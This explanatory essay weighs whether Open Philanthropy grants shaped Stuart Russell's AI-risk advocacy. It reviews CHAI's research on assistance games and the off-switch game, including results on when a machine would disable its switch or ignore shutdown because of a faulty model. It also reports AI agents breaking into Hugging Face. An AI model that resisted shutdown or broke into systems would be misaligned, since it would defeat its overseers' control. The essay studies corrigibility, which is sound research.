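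Four months after signing the letter that called for a pause, Russell left the pause out of his testimony and asked for rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Companies would have to show that a product is safe before selling it, and if they couldn't, "so be it". He argued that licensing needn't be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and roughly 50,000 new restaurants open every year. In December he added a list of "red lines", including AI systems copying themselves or breaking into other computers. If a system crossed one, regulators would take it off the market. Every copy of an open-source model would also have to contain code for shutting it down.

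Other demands have barely changed since 2023, when Russell suggested to the senators that chips could check software and refuse to run anything not known to be safe. In November 2026 he was still proposing that manufacturers build an unremovable lock into chips.

Russell has asked for more in one respect since 2023, when he wanted proof of safety before a system was released. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), his June column called for licenses and minimum safety standards before companies build the most advanced systems. The *Science* article, which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, had already proposed this for AI agents that plan over long periods and are too capable to test safely. Russell played down the superintelligence statement of October 2025, saying it simply required adequate safety measures and was not a ban or a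 moratorium in the usual sense.

### Other explanations for the harder line

The timing of his grants doesn't match these dates well. His demands did not change in 2016, or in 2020, when Open Philanthropy was deciding on the renewal. When he signed the pause letter, the renewal still had almost three years to run. The October 2025 statement came closer to a funding deadline, about three months before the money was due to run out, but by then he had supported restrictions of this kind for over two years.

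Advances in AI explain Russell's warnings better than the grants do. In July 2023 he told senators that language models couldn't plan well or even add long numbers reliably, but warned them not to be complacent because many groups were working on such weaknesses. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, crossing a red line he had proposed when such a break-in was still hypothetical.

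People with different funding also changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until May 2023, had expected human-level AI in 30 to 50 years or more, and cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. That was a bigger revision than any Russell had published by then, and Hinton's employer stood to lose from the alarm. Bengio also became much more worried that year, but he is a less useful comparison because Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.4 million for his Montreal institute in 2017.

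By 2026 people in the AI industry were also calling for restraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that people at the AI labs wanted the government to verify that every company was slowing down, since none could safely do so alone. Russell had made the same point in February. Bove reported that he told AFP the chief executives wanted to "disarm" but investors would throw out any who tried it unilaterally. In August, according to AInauten, he used the employees' letter, by then with 1,367 signatures, to argue that fear of an AI catastrophe is not a fringe view. By September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both agreed that AI development needed to slow down. If the people who sell the technology had moved this far, the grants are not needed to explain Russell's own shift.

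### Where he and his funder part ways

There is no record of Open Philanthropy publicly backing either the pause letter or the call to prohibit superintelligence. Karnofsky wrote in October 2023, while still working there, that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He recommended responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise in advance to stop if their models develop dangerous abilities that they can't control. Russell put less faith in promises, and pointed out to the senators that the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 included only an agreement to "give significant attention" to unacceptable behavior by their systems.

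Russell's clearest disagreement is with Anthropic, whose shares made a lot of money for the donors behind Open Philanthropy. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, adopt common standards and let independent evaluators work inside them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. According to InternetUA, Russell rejected the idea in the Guardian and repeated his criticism in his October interview. He argued that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slower race leaves for meeting them, and imagined Boeing releasing a new airliner every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He granted that Amodei's proposal partly overlapped with his own, but he didn't soften his demand.

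Russell objects to governments regulating speed itself. In AFP's report from New Delhi in February, Forster (2026) described him as calling for governments to "pull the brakes", which taken literally suggests the opposite. But the phrase is the reporter's, and a certificate that takes years to earn would slow companies down even if governments did not regulate speed.

Russell and his funder held similar views on other policies. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser published 12 tentative ideas for US policy, including licenses for developing the most advanced models, security features in chips, and ways to shut down large training runs quickly. Three months later Russell asked a Senate subcommittee for similar measures in all three areas. He could as easily have got these ideas from the general debate as from his funder's circle. Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the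 same subcommittee in May, and Russell credited his shutdown requirement to guidelines from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank in Washington.

Disagreeing with a funder is a good test of independence only if the grantee risks losing something by it. Open Philanthropy added $600,000 to CHAI's renewal in April 2024, a year after Russell signed the pause letter, so the letter evidently didn't bother it much. A funder may even like having a grantee who calls for stricter measures than it does, because that makes its own proposals look moderate. Russell's dispute with Amodei is better evidence, because it came while donors with Anthropic money were preparing to give far more to AI safety, and a researcher hoping for some of that money would have had a reason to be polite.

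### What he disclosed

Russell's Senate testimony doesn't mention CHAI, Open Philanthropy or FLI. He introduced himself as a researcher with more than 40 years in the field, and listed the international bodies he advised on regulation, such as the OECD and UNESCO. He also cited *Human Compatible* four times. When he asked for more federal support for safety research, he noted that foundations and private individuals were paying for most of it, but didn't add that his own center was an example. The December statement doesn't disclose funding either.

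This broke no rule. The Senate has no chamber-wide equivalent of the House rule that witnesses must declare federal grants and money from foreign governments, and even the House rule doesn't cover gifts from private foundations to a witness's university. The funding wasn't secret either, because CHAI names its sponsors on its website, where it also posted the testimony as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

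Not mentioning Open Philanthropy was still a significant omission. Russell was asking Congress for money for his own field and for rules that his main funder broadly favored, and few senators will have looked up who funds his center. In the same testimony he praised the "disinterested third-party institutions" that keep other industries honest, such as audit firms and notaries. Auditors have to declare their interests, and Russell could have met a similar standard with one sentence naming Open Philanthropy.

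News reports also tend to leave out the funding. Bove's article mentions that Russell founded a center for AI safety but not who paid for it, though that was the reporter's choice, not Russell's. Nobody seems to have caught Russell denying or hiding the grants, though he tends not to mention them to people who don't already know about them.

### What the dates leave open

The early documents are strong evidence against the simplest charge, that Open Philanthropy's money gave Russell his opinions. They aren't evidence against the possibility that Open Philanthropy chose him because he already held those opinions, since his concerns were public on Edge.org in 2014.

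Russell had funding, or the prospect of it, before August 2016. FLI began funding him in 2015. He spoke with GiveWell in February 2014, two months before the article with Hawking, so he knew by then that people connected to a large foundation were taking an interest. A strict critic could therefore accept only the textbook as evidence that predates any possible donor. The textbook raised the prospect of extinction in 2003 and the difficulty of specifying objectives by 2010, and these two points make up most of his later argument.

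The dates also don't show how much he would have said without the grants. Comparing his yearly number of public appearances with Hinton's or Bengio's would give some idea, but no such count appears to exist.

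## What the center's published research shows

Most of CHAI's published work consists of theorems and experiments, so readers can check it without trusting Russell or his donors. It supports his claim that a machine sure of its objective can have a reason to stop people from switching it off. CHAI researchers have also proved that his remedy, a machine unsure of what people want, reliably defers to them only under certain conditions. Very little of the work estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

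### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, defined the version that CHAI's work builds on. The machine starts with probabilities for the things the person might want and revises them as it watches what she does. It receives the same reward as she does, so it does well only by helping her.

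The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out someone's goals from their behavior. Russell had been publishing on this since 1998. The older method had two flaws as a way to build a helpful machine. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted her goal would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumed that people act as if nobody were learning from them, although a good teacher will do a task inefficiently to make a point.

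The paper illustrates teaching with an example in which a woman values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, provided the robot understands that she is teaching it.

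The authors first posted this paper in June 2016, two months before CHAI's launch. They thanked CHAI, FLI, DARPA, and a Berkeley center for self-driving research for support, so the paper did have interested donors. But the idea is older than the grants. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on the same framework, credits Alan Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games.

### The off-switch game

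CHAI's best-known result, *The Off-Switch Game*, first appeared on 24 November 2016, after the center's launch, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) thanked Open Philanthropy by name. Russell had described the problem in 2014, so Open Philanthropy paid for a formal treatment of a worry he already had.

The paper addresses a dispute between experts over whether a machine would resist being switched off. Some had argued that it would have no reason to unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, and the paper cites an article about the views of LeCun, Facebook's AI expert. Russell answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

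In the game, a machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which value is correct.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
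|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Acting gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. The machine therefore does best by leaving her in control of the switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that asking the person is better than acting alone at any probabilities, as long as the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad and the person always chooses correctly. Even a machine that is 90% sure the action is good should ask, since asking gives 9 and acting gives 7. But the advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. A machine with no doubt gains nothing from asking, and if it thinks the person might make a mistake, it does better by disabling the switch. This is a precise version of Russell's warning about machines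 with fixed objectives.

The authors also found that making a machine more uncertain than the facts justify strengthens its reason to accept oversight but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. A company selling AI could therefore have a commercial reason to build a less controllable machine.

### When the person errs or the machine's model is wrong

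The proof assumes that the person makes good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

In the example above, if the person gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 10% that is still 4.6, but above about 43% the machine does better by switching itself off. For the machine that is 90% sure, asking is worth 9 − 11*e* and acting is worth 7, so once she errs more than about 18% of the time, it acts without asking because it is trying to help her.

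*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of human error and any belief the machine might hold. Its conclusion describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the more damaging objection that the machine's own model might contain a mistake. An incorrigible machine is one that resists correction. In the example, a programmer types +20 instead of −20, so the machine calculates that the action is good in every case. When the person tells it to stop, it treats her order as a mistake and goes ahead.

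Carey's own game gives the machine a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine count the −50 as +54. So in 5% of cases, the machine takes the risky action and loses 50, whatever the person tells it. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, and since nobody can gain more than 2, the average result is negative. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it.

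The objection matters because people mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong, and a mistake in the machine's model is one of the most likely failures. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify on its own. Forcing the machine to obey the command made the game worth 0.9 on average. But when the faulty machine could avoid the place where the command worked, it did. Carey still thought researchers could probably describe a suitable system within the CIRL framework.

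CHAI has conceded most of this criticism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already left the effects of a wrong model to future work. In the center's 2020 report, Russell and his staff called the off-switch result a "partial solution" and agreed that a machine wrongly convinced it knew people's preferences could still resist shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by CHAI's Andrew Critch and David Krueger, also cites Carey's objection. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, which answers part of the complaint about human error. In 2020, CHAI still listed as an open question whether a machine could start with beliefs broad enough to avoid Carey's problem.

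Carey's research had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose advisory board Russell has served on, according to the same 2020 report. So people close to Russell published one of the strongest objections to his theorem without funding from an AI company.

### Awkward results from CHAI itself

Russell has since co-authored a paper with a result that limits his own remedy. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows, and proved that a machine trying to help a perfectly rational person may still sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

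In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether its code is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, so the machine that serves her best acts without asking her half the time.

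This does no harm here, since she is better off on average. But the people who worry most about shutdown are thinking of machines that have far more information than their overseers, and in that situation the original guarantee fails. Garber and colleagues also showed that obvious fixes, such as giving the person more information or letting her and the machine exchange a limited number of messages, can make the machine defer less. But if the machine can share everything it has observed with her, it can always leave the decision to her.

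Recent work has made assistance games more practical but has also exposed other limits. *AssistanceZero* handles about 10^400 possible goals, far more than earlier work did. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, gave the first learning methods for repeated assistance games that provably run in a reasonable time. Over a long interaction, the methods guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what a perfectly coordinated person and machine could achieve. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary tasks may go much better, but it is a sobering limit for a center that promises "provably beneficial" machines.

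*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a machine should learn from a single human action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. A machine that misjudges the strategy will draw the wrong conclusion from the action, much as Carey's faulty machine does.

Researchers who mainly wanted to promote Russell's remedy would have little reason to publish such results. But the results are only weak evidence of independence from Open Philanthropy, because a proof that a safety method fails is a reason to do more safety research, which Open Philanthropy funds. A paper showing that machines will be easy to control would be stronger evidence, and CHAI isn't known to have published one.

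CHAI's work on social media comes closer to embarrassing its donors, whose fortune came from Facebook. According to the 2020 report, systems that choose what users see erode civility and arguably threaten political stability. In the 2023 report, Russell and his staff wrote that he had helped get such systems treated as "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Moskovitz had left Facebook long before, so the criticism may not have bothered him.

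### What a reader can check

Anyone can redo the sum that gives +6, and a mathematician can check the proof behind it. Carey found the theorem's weakness by examining its assumptions and did not need to consider its authors' motives.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example are inputs someone has to choose. A forecast based on the off-switch game also requires judging whether companies will build machines that pursue fixed objectives, how capable those machines will become, and whether engineers will notice problems in time. Russell's funding is relevant to those judgments but not to whether the proof is valid.

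Two other judgments lie between the proof and the forecast. One is whether a simple model resembles the real world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that they believed their core insights would apply more widely, an opinion that isn't part of the proof. The other is what to study. A funder can't make a false theorem true, but if it pays people to work on shutdown instead of, say, algorithmic bias, readers will see more theorems about shutdown.

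Other researchers can also check the center's experiments. In one, CHAI researchers beat a Go program that plays better than any human, using a strategy that Russell and his staff called silly and that no human would fall for. Others can replay the games, but they will still disagree about what the result means, since it shows that powerful systems have serious hidden flaws and that they are less capable than they look.

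### How much of the work concerns catastrophe

CHAI researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, according to Russell and his staff, and its students published another 32 in the year to April 2023. Few of these papers are about catastrophe. Of the 14 main outputs in the 2020 report, *ARCHES* is the only research study devoted to existential risk, which it relates to 29 areas of AI research. *Human Compatible* makes the case for concern about that risk to general readers. Most of the other items cover assistance games, robots that learn from people, cooperation between machines and weaknesses in game-playing systems.

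The 2023 report lists 12 different papers by Russell, and none of their titles mentions extinction or catastrophe, though one is a call in *Nature* for a ban on AI weapons. Titles are a rough guide, because fear of losing control of AI motivates work like the off-switch game even where that fear doesn't appear in the mathematics. Still, someone who knew Russell only from the news would have a poor idea of what his center does. The same report lists a selection of 37 articles and media appearances, 23 of them from the ten weeks after the pause letter of March 2023.

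CHAI's *Our People* describes an assistant, employed by BERI, whose duties include public relations for Russell and whose main purpose is to support his "AI safety research and advocacy goals". Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to BERI may have paid for this job. The job is better evidence of amplification than anything in the papers.

### Where its people work

Our People lists 22 alumni, including former staff and fellows as well as students.

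| Employer or position listed | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Meta | 7 |
| University professorships | 5 |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 |
| Other companies | 2 |
| Doctoral study | 2 |
| Not stated | 1 |

Three of the seven at large AI companies work at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI.

Some apparent agreement among experts is less impressive because it involves CHAI alumni. Dan Hendrycks, a former CHAI doctoral student, runs the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Russell signed. Critch, the *ARCHES* co-author, has supported the work of both BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CHAI's second-largest listed donor, so the center and its donors aren't always clearly separate.

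Two of CHAI's founding professors have had close ties to AI companies. Pieter Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and the off-switch paper lists OpenAI among his affiliations. He later co-founded the robotics company Covariant, and Amazon hired him in 2024. Anca Dragan, another co-author of that paper, began leading AI safety work at Google DeepMind the same year. Both have had employers who would lose money under the strict rules Russell wants, so their interests partly differ from his. Their names on the early papers are some reassurance that the work wasn't written only by people with something to gain from alarm about AI, but co-writing the mathematics doesn't commit them to Russell's view of how likely a catastrophe is.

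## Studies of how funding changes research

Researchers have repeatedly found that medical studies sponsored by a product's maker favor the product more often than other studies do. Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of AI risk papers by funder. Studies of AI funding mostly count who pays whom, or look at which topics and tools are associated with which funding sources. CHAI's main funder supports a cause and doesn't sell a product, so the most relevant evidence is about how funders affect which questions researchers study.

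### Drug companies and their trials

Most published medical trials name their sponsor, so researchers can compare results by funder. They have done so in hundreds of papers since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices, to compare how often manufacturers' trials and other trials favored the product.

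| What they compared | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favored the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Authors' conclusions favored the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 of 100 independent trials reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored trials would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything. The last row suggests that researchers in sponsored trials were more inclined to overstate how good their results were. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

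Poor methods didn't explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they lost track of patients, or whether they reported only some of their outcomes. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Someone who assessed the sponsored trials with the usual checklist would have found little wrong, and could still have ended up too optimistic about the products.

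One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a perfectly run trial of this kind doesn't show whether a competitor's drug works better. Companies may also prefer to fund trials they expect to favor their drug. Either way, the bias arises before anyone collects data, so checking the data won't reveal it.

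The difference in results between funding sources varies a lot. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The difference may be small in nutrition, where an analysis cited in *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded studies.

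The effect of funding looks very large in reviews of artificial sweeteners. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found favorable results in three of four reviews funded by sweetener companies, against one of ten funded by governments and nonprofits. But with only four industry reviews, the true ratio between those two rates could be anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 50.

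### Sugar and the choice of questions

Funders can also affect research by changing which questions scientists ask. For example, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses 319 internal documents to reconstruct the American sugar industry's part in a government program against tooth decay.

The sugar industry's research foundation knew by 1950 that sugar damages teeth. Its annual report that year said it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency, began planning a program to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. The foundation then helped fund a British project on a vaccine against decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, so that people could go on eating sugar. Government scientists had already tried both ideas in animals, and had doubts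 about the vaccine by 1962.

In October 1969 the foundation's successor held its own expert panel on tooth decay, and eight of the nine members of the agency's steering committee took part. The industry group then sent the agency a report. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the agency's 1971 call for research proposals and found 78% of the industry's report in the call, either word for word or in paraphrase. The program's initial priorities left out research that could have hurt the industry, and the program failed to reduce tooth decay significantly.

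The sugar industry could influence the National Caries Program's priorities without anyone faking a result, and some of the research the program favored, such as work on fluoride, was worthwhile. The overlap between the industry's report and the program's priorities is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the same scientists sat on both the industry's and the program's panels and may have brought their own ideas to the report. Kearns and colleagues also relied on one adviser's papers and couldn't interview the people involved.

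The tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research announced in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco companies with technology companies, points out that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous.

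The public knows this because lawsuits released more than 70 million pages of tobacco documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. No comparable archive exists for AI philanthropy, so outsiders see only what funders choose to publish.

Funders can also shape a field without giving instructions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. The scientists are sincere, but the funding helps them publish more and get promoted, and some go on to advise governments or choose the next generation of researchers. Open Philanthropy chose Russell in a very similar way, though without the commercial motive.

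According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some studies have found that industry money clearly skews academic agendas, while others haven't. Many of these studies rely on asking researchers, who may not notice the influence.

### Company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to find out how many AI professors had received money from technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

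| Professors | Company grant or award | None | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four departments | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Berkeley only, all subjects | 18 | 27 | 33 |

Among professors with known funding, 52% had taken company money. The share was 58% among those who had written about AI ethics, but it was also 58% among all the AI professors in this group, so the counts don't suggest that companies were singling out ethicists. Berkeley had the lowest share of the four departments, at 40%. The counts don't show how Russell was classified.

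The large number of unknowns makes all these shares uncertain. The overall share would be 29% if none of the 118 professors in the last column had taken company money, and 73% if all of them had. The counts also treat a single small award the same as years of heavy funding. If internships, jobs and graduate fellowships are included, the share with any financial tie rises to 84%, and 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known funding have one. Ties this common can't help a listener choose between experts.

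The comparison with tobacco made the paper controversial. Reviewers at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial" before another conference accepted it (Williams 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*). Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the comparison partly to provoke a reaction and that they can't show that technology companies intend to influence anyone, but they argue that the money distorts research regardless of intent. They might be right, but their counts can't show that distortion because they didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google.

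Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite each other. These counts rely on acknowledgments, so they miss researchers who work for the companies.

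*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined how 104,226 scientific papers used AI models. Private funding was associated with scientists modifying models or building on them, and public funding with using models that anyone can download. Credits for companies' cloud services were associated with less use of downloadable models. The study groups Open Philanthropy with Google and Nvidia as private funders, so it can't show whether a foundation behaves differently from a company. It measured which tools scientists used, not what they concluded.

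A study of social media research comes closer to the kind of comparison that would help in judging Russell's independence. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author who had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Readers could see such a tie in only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered.

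Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer that scientists study users' mistakes instead of product design. But the pattern doesn't prove that money influenced which topics were studied, since scientists who want to study users may need the companies' data more often. CHAI's criticism of the systems that choose what users see belongs to the research area with fewer industry ties.

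Companies also strongly influence AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 papers on generative AI from company labs between 2020 and March 2025, averaging 78 citations each. The labs' lead over universities in total citations was even larger in safety and reliability research than in generative AI research as a whole. Open Philanthropy may dominate philanthropic funding of AI safety, but it competes with much richer organisations for influence over the field.

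### Philanthropy and the culture of AI safety

Research on philanthropic money in AI safety is mostly descriptive. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe how it grows through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and how large donations pay for much of that growth. As an example of a sudden boost, they cite the FTX Future Fund, whose 2022 grants helped the community spread its ideas well beyond its own members.

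The researchers argue that people need to understand the culture of AI safety to evaluate its claims, because it combines moral convictions with factual claims. That is a good reason to examine the claims more closely, but it doesn't show that any are false. The researchers also deliberately left out other communities, including critics who focus on AI's present harms. Those critics have shared values and foundations of their own, so it's hard to tell which features of this culture are peculiar to AI safety.

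Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy had directed $330 million to the field by 2023, and that the money let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Their chapter is a history, so they don't test what the field would have looked like without the money. They describe a small field, in which some lines of research have no more than a few dozen people. One funder's opinion about which research is promising can decide whether such a line continues.

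They also worry that friendships and shared history between AI companies and AI safety people could make funders reluctant to pay for work that is too hostile to the companies. If so, Open Philanthropy's money would push its grantees toward alarm about AI in general and politeness about particular companies. The net effect on someone like Russell, who is alarmed about both, would be hard to predict.

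CHAI is less exposed to some of these problems than most of the field. Campos and Schiff note that AI safety researchers often share work on forums without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field avoided academia's problems by building its own institutions outside the universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. CHAI sends most of its papers to general AI conferences, whose reviewers usually have no connection with Open Philanthropy.

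### What carries over to CHAI

Lisa Bero, who worked on the Cochrane review, has also written about the difference between opinions and conflicts of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) suggests three tests for a conflict of interest: a person could in principle get rid of it, it pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and its effects can spread far beyond that person. Under the first test, for example, a scientist can sell shares but can't shed training or convictions.

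By these tests, Russell's long-held belief that AI is dangerous is an ordinary interest, even though critics may think it biases him. The CHAI grants look more like a conflict of interest, because the university could decline them and they pay for students, workshops and outreach that spread a point of view. The direction of the pressure is less certain than it is with drug company funding, for the reason Campos and Schiff give. Bero and Grundy's evidence also concerns commercial sponsors, and nobody has shown that foundations have effects as large.

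There are reasons to expect foundation funding to bias findings less than drug company funding does. Open Philanthropy loses no sales if CHAI finds that some danger is smaller than people feared, and it could move the money to its grants for malaria or pandemics. Anyone can also read CHAI's proofs, whereas a drug company may hold trial data that nobody else can see.

Open Philanthropy has also funded challenges to its own views. In March 2023 it launched a prize contest for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and received 135 entries. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters estimated the risks of human extinction. The general forecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the specialists did. This is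 good evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement, but small, one-time prizes don't show what would happen to a center that depended on the funder and came to disagree with it.

A foundation with a cause can still want research to reach a particular conclusion. Its AI staff have built careers on the idea that AI poses a serious danger, and their program would lose its purpose if everyone agreed that it didn't.

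The professor in the earlier example is four times as likely to warn about AI if it is dangerous as if it isn't. As a rough illustration, if funding biased Russell as much as it biases the average drug trial's conclusions, he would raise 1.34 times as many false alarms, and that ratio would fall from four to about three. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AI is dangerous would then move to about 25% after hearing his warning, instead of 31%. The 1.34 isn't an estimate of Russell's bias, because it averages over many products and includes the effect of companies choosing which trials to run. But with a bias of that size, his warning would keep most of its force as evidence.

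Funders' influence on the research agenda is the greater worry. Drug companies have rivals, and governments and universities also pay for trials, whereas CHAI's three largest listed donors shared one view of the danger. Feedback is also slow, so a mistaken agenda could last for decades. A drug that doesn't work will eventually disappoint doctors, but Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can learn from repeated extinctions, so donors have to judge their grants by indirect signs and their own theories.

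The comparison with the sugar industry also has limits. The industry steered a public program away from a harm that its own product caused, while Open Philanthropy paid people to study a harm that it feared. Its CHAI grants added to public research money and did not redirect it. That distinction is less clear for a National Science Foundation program on the safety of machine learning systems, which Open Philanthropy helped fund in 2023.

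### The same standard for Russell's opponents

The medical evidence applies most directly to people employed by AI companies, as Yann LeCun was at Meta. Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on people continuing to buy the technology.

Companies that fund professors have a stronger commercial motive than Russell's funder, because they can lose money if regulators act on a finding. But the professors may be less dependent on their funders than Russell is. A professor with one award from Google and several federal grants could get by without Google's support, while Russell could not easily have replaced Open Philanthropy. Abdalla and Abdalla's counts don't include amounts, so they don't show how many company-funded professors depend on that money as heavily as CHAI has depended on Open Philanthropy's.

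Some researchers who think talk of extinction distracts from real harms also receive foundation money. Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work independently of technology companies. Its funders include the MacArthur, Ford and Open Society foundations, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. These foundations also have causes, and presumably chose Gebru partly for her views, much as Open Philanthropy chose Russell. If being chosen this way makes his work suspect, it makes hers suspect too. It is more sensible to treat both as sincere people whose funders liked their existing views.

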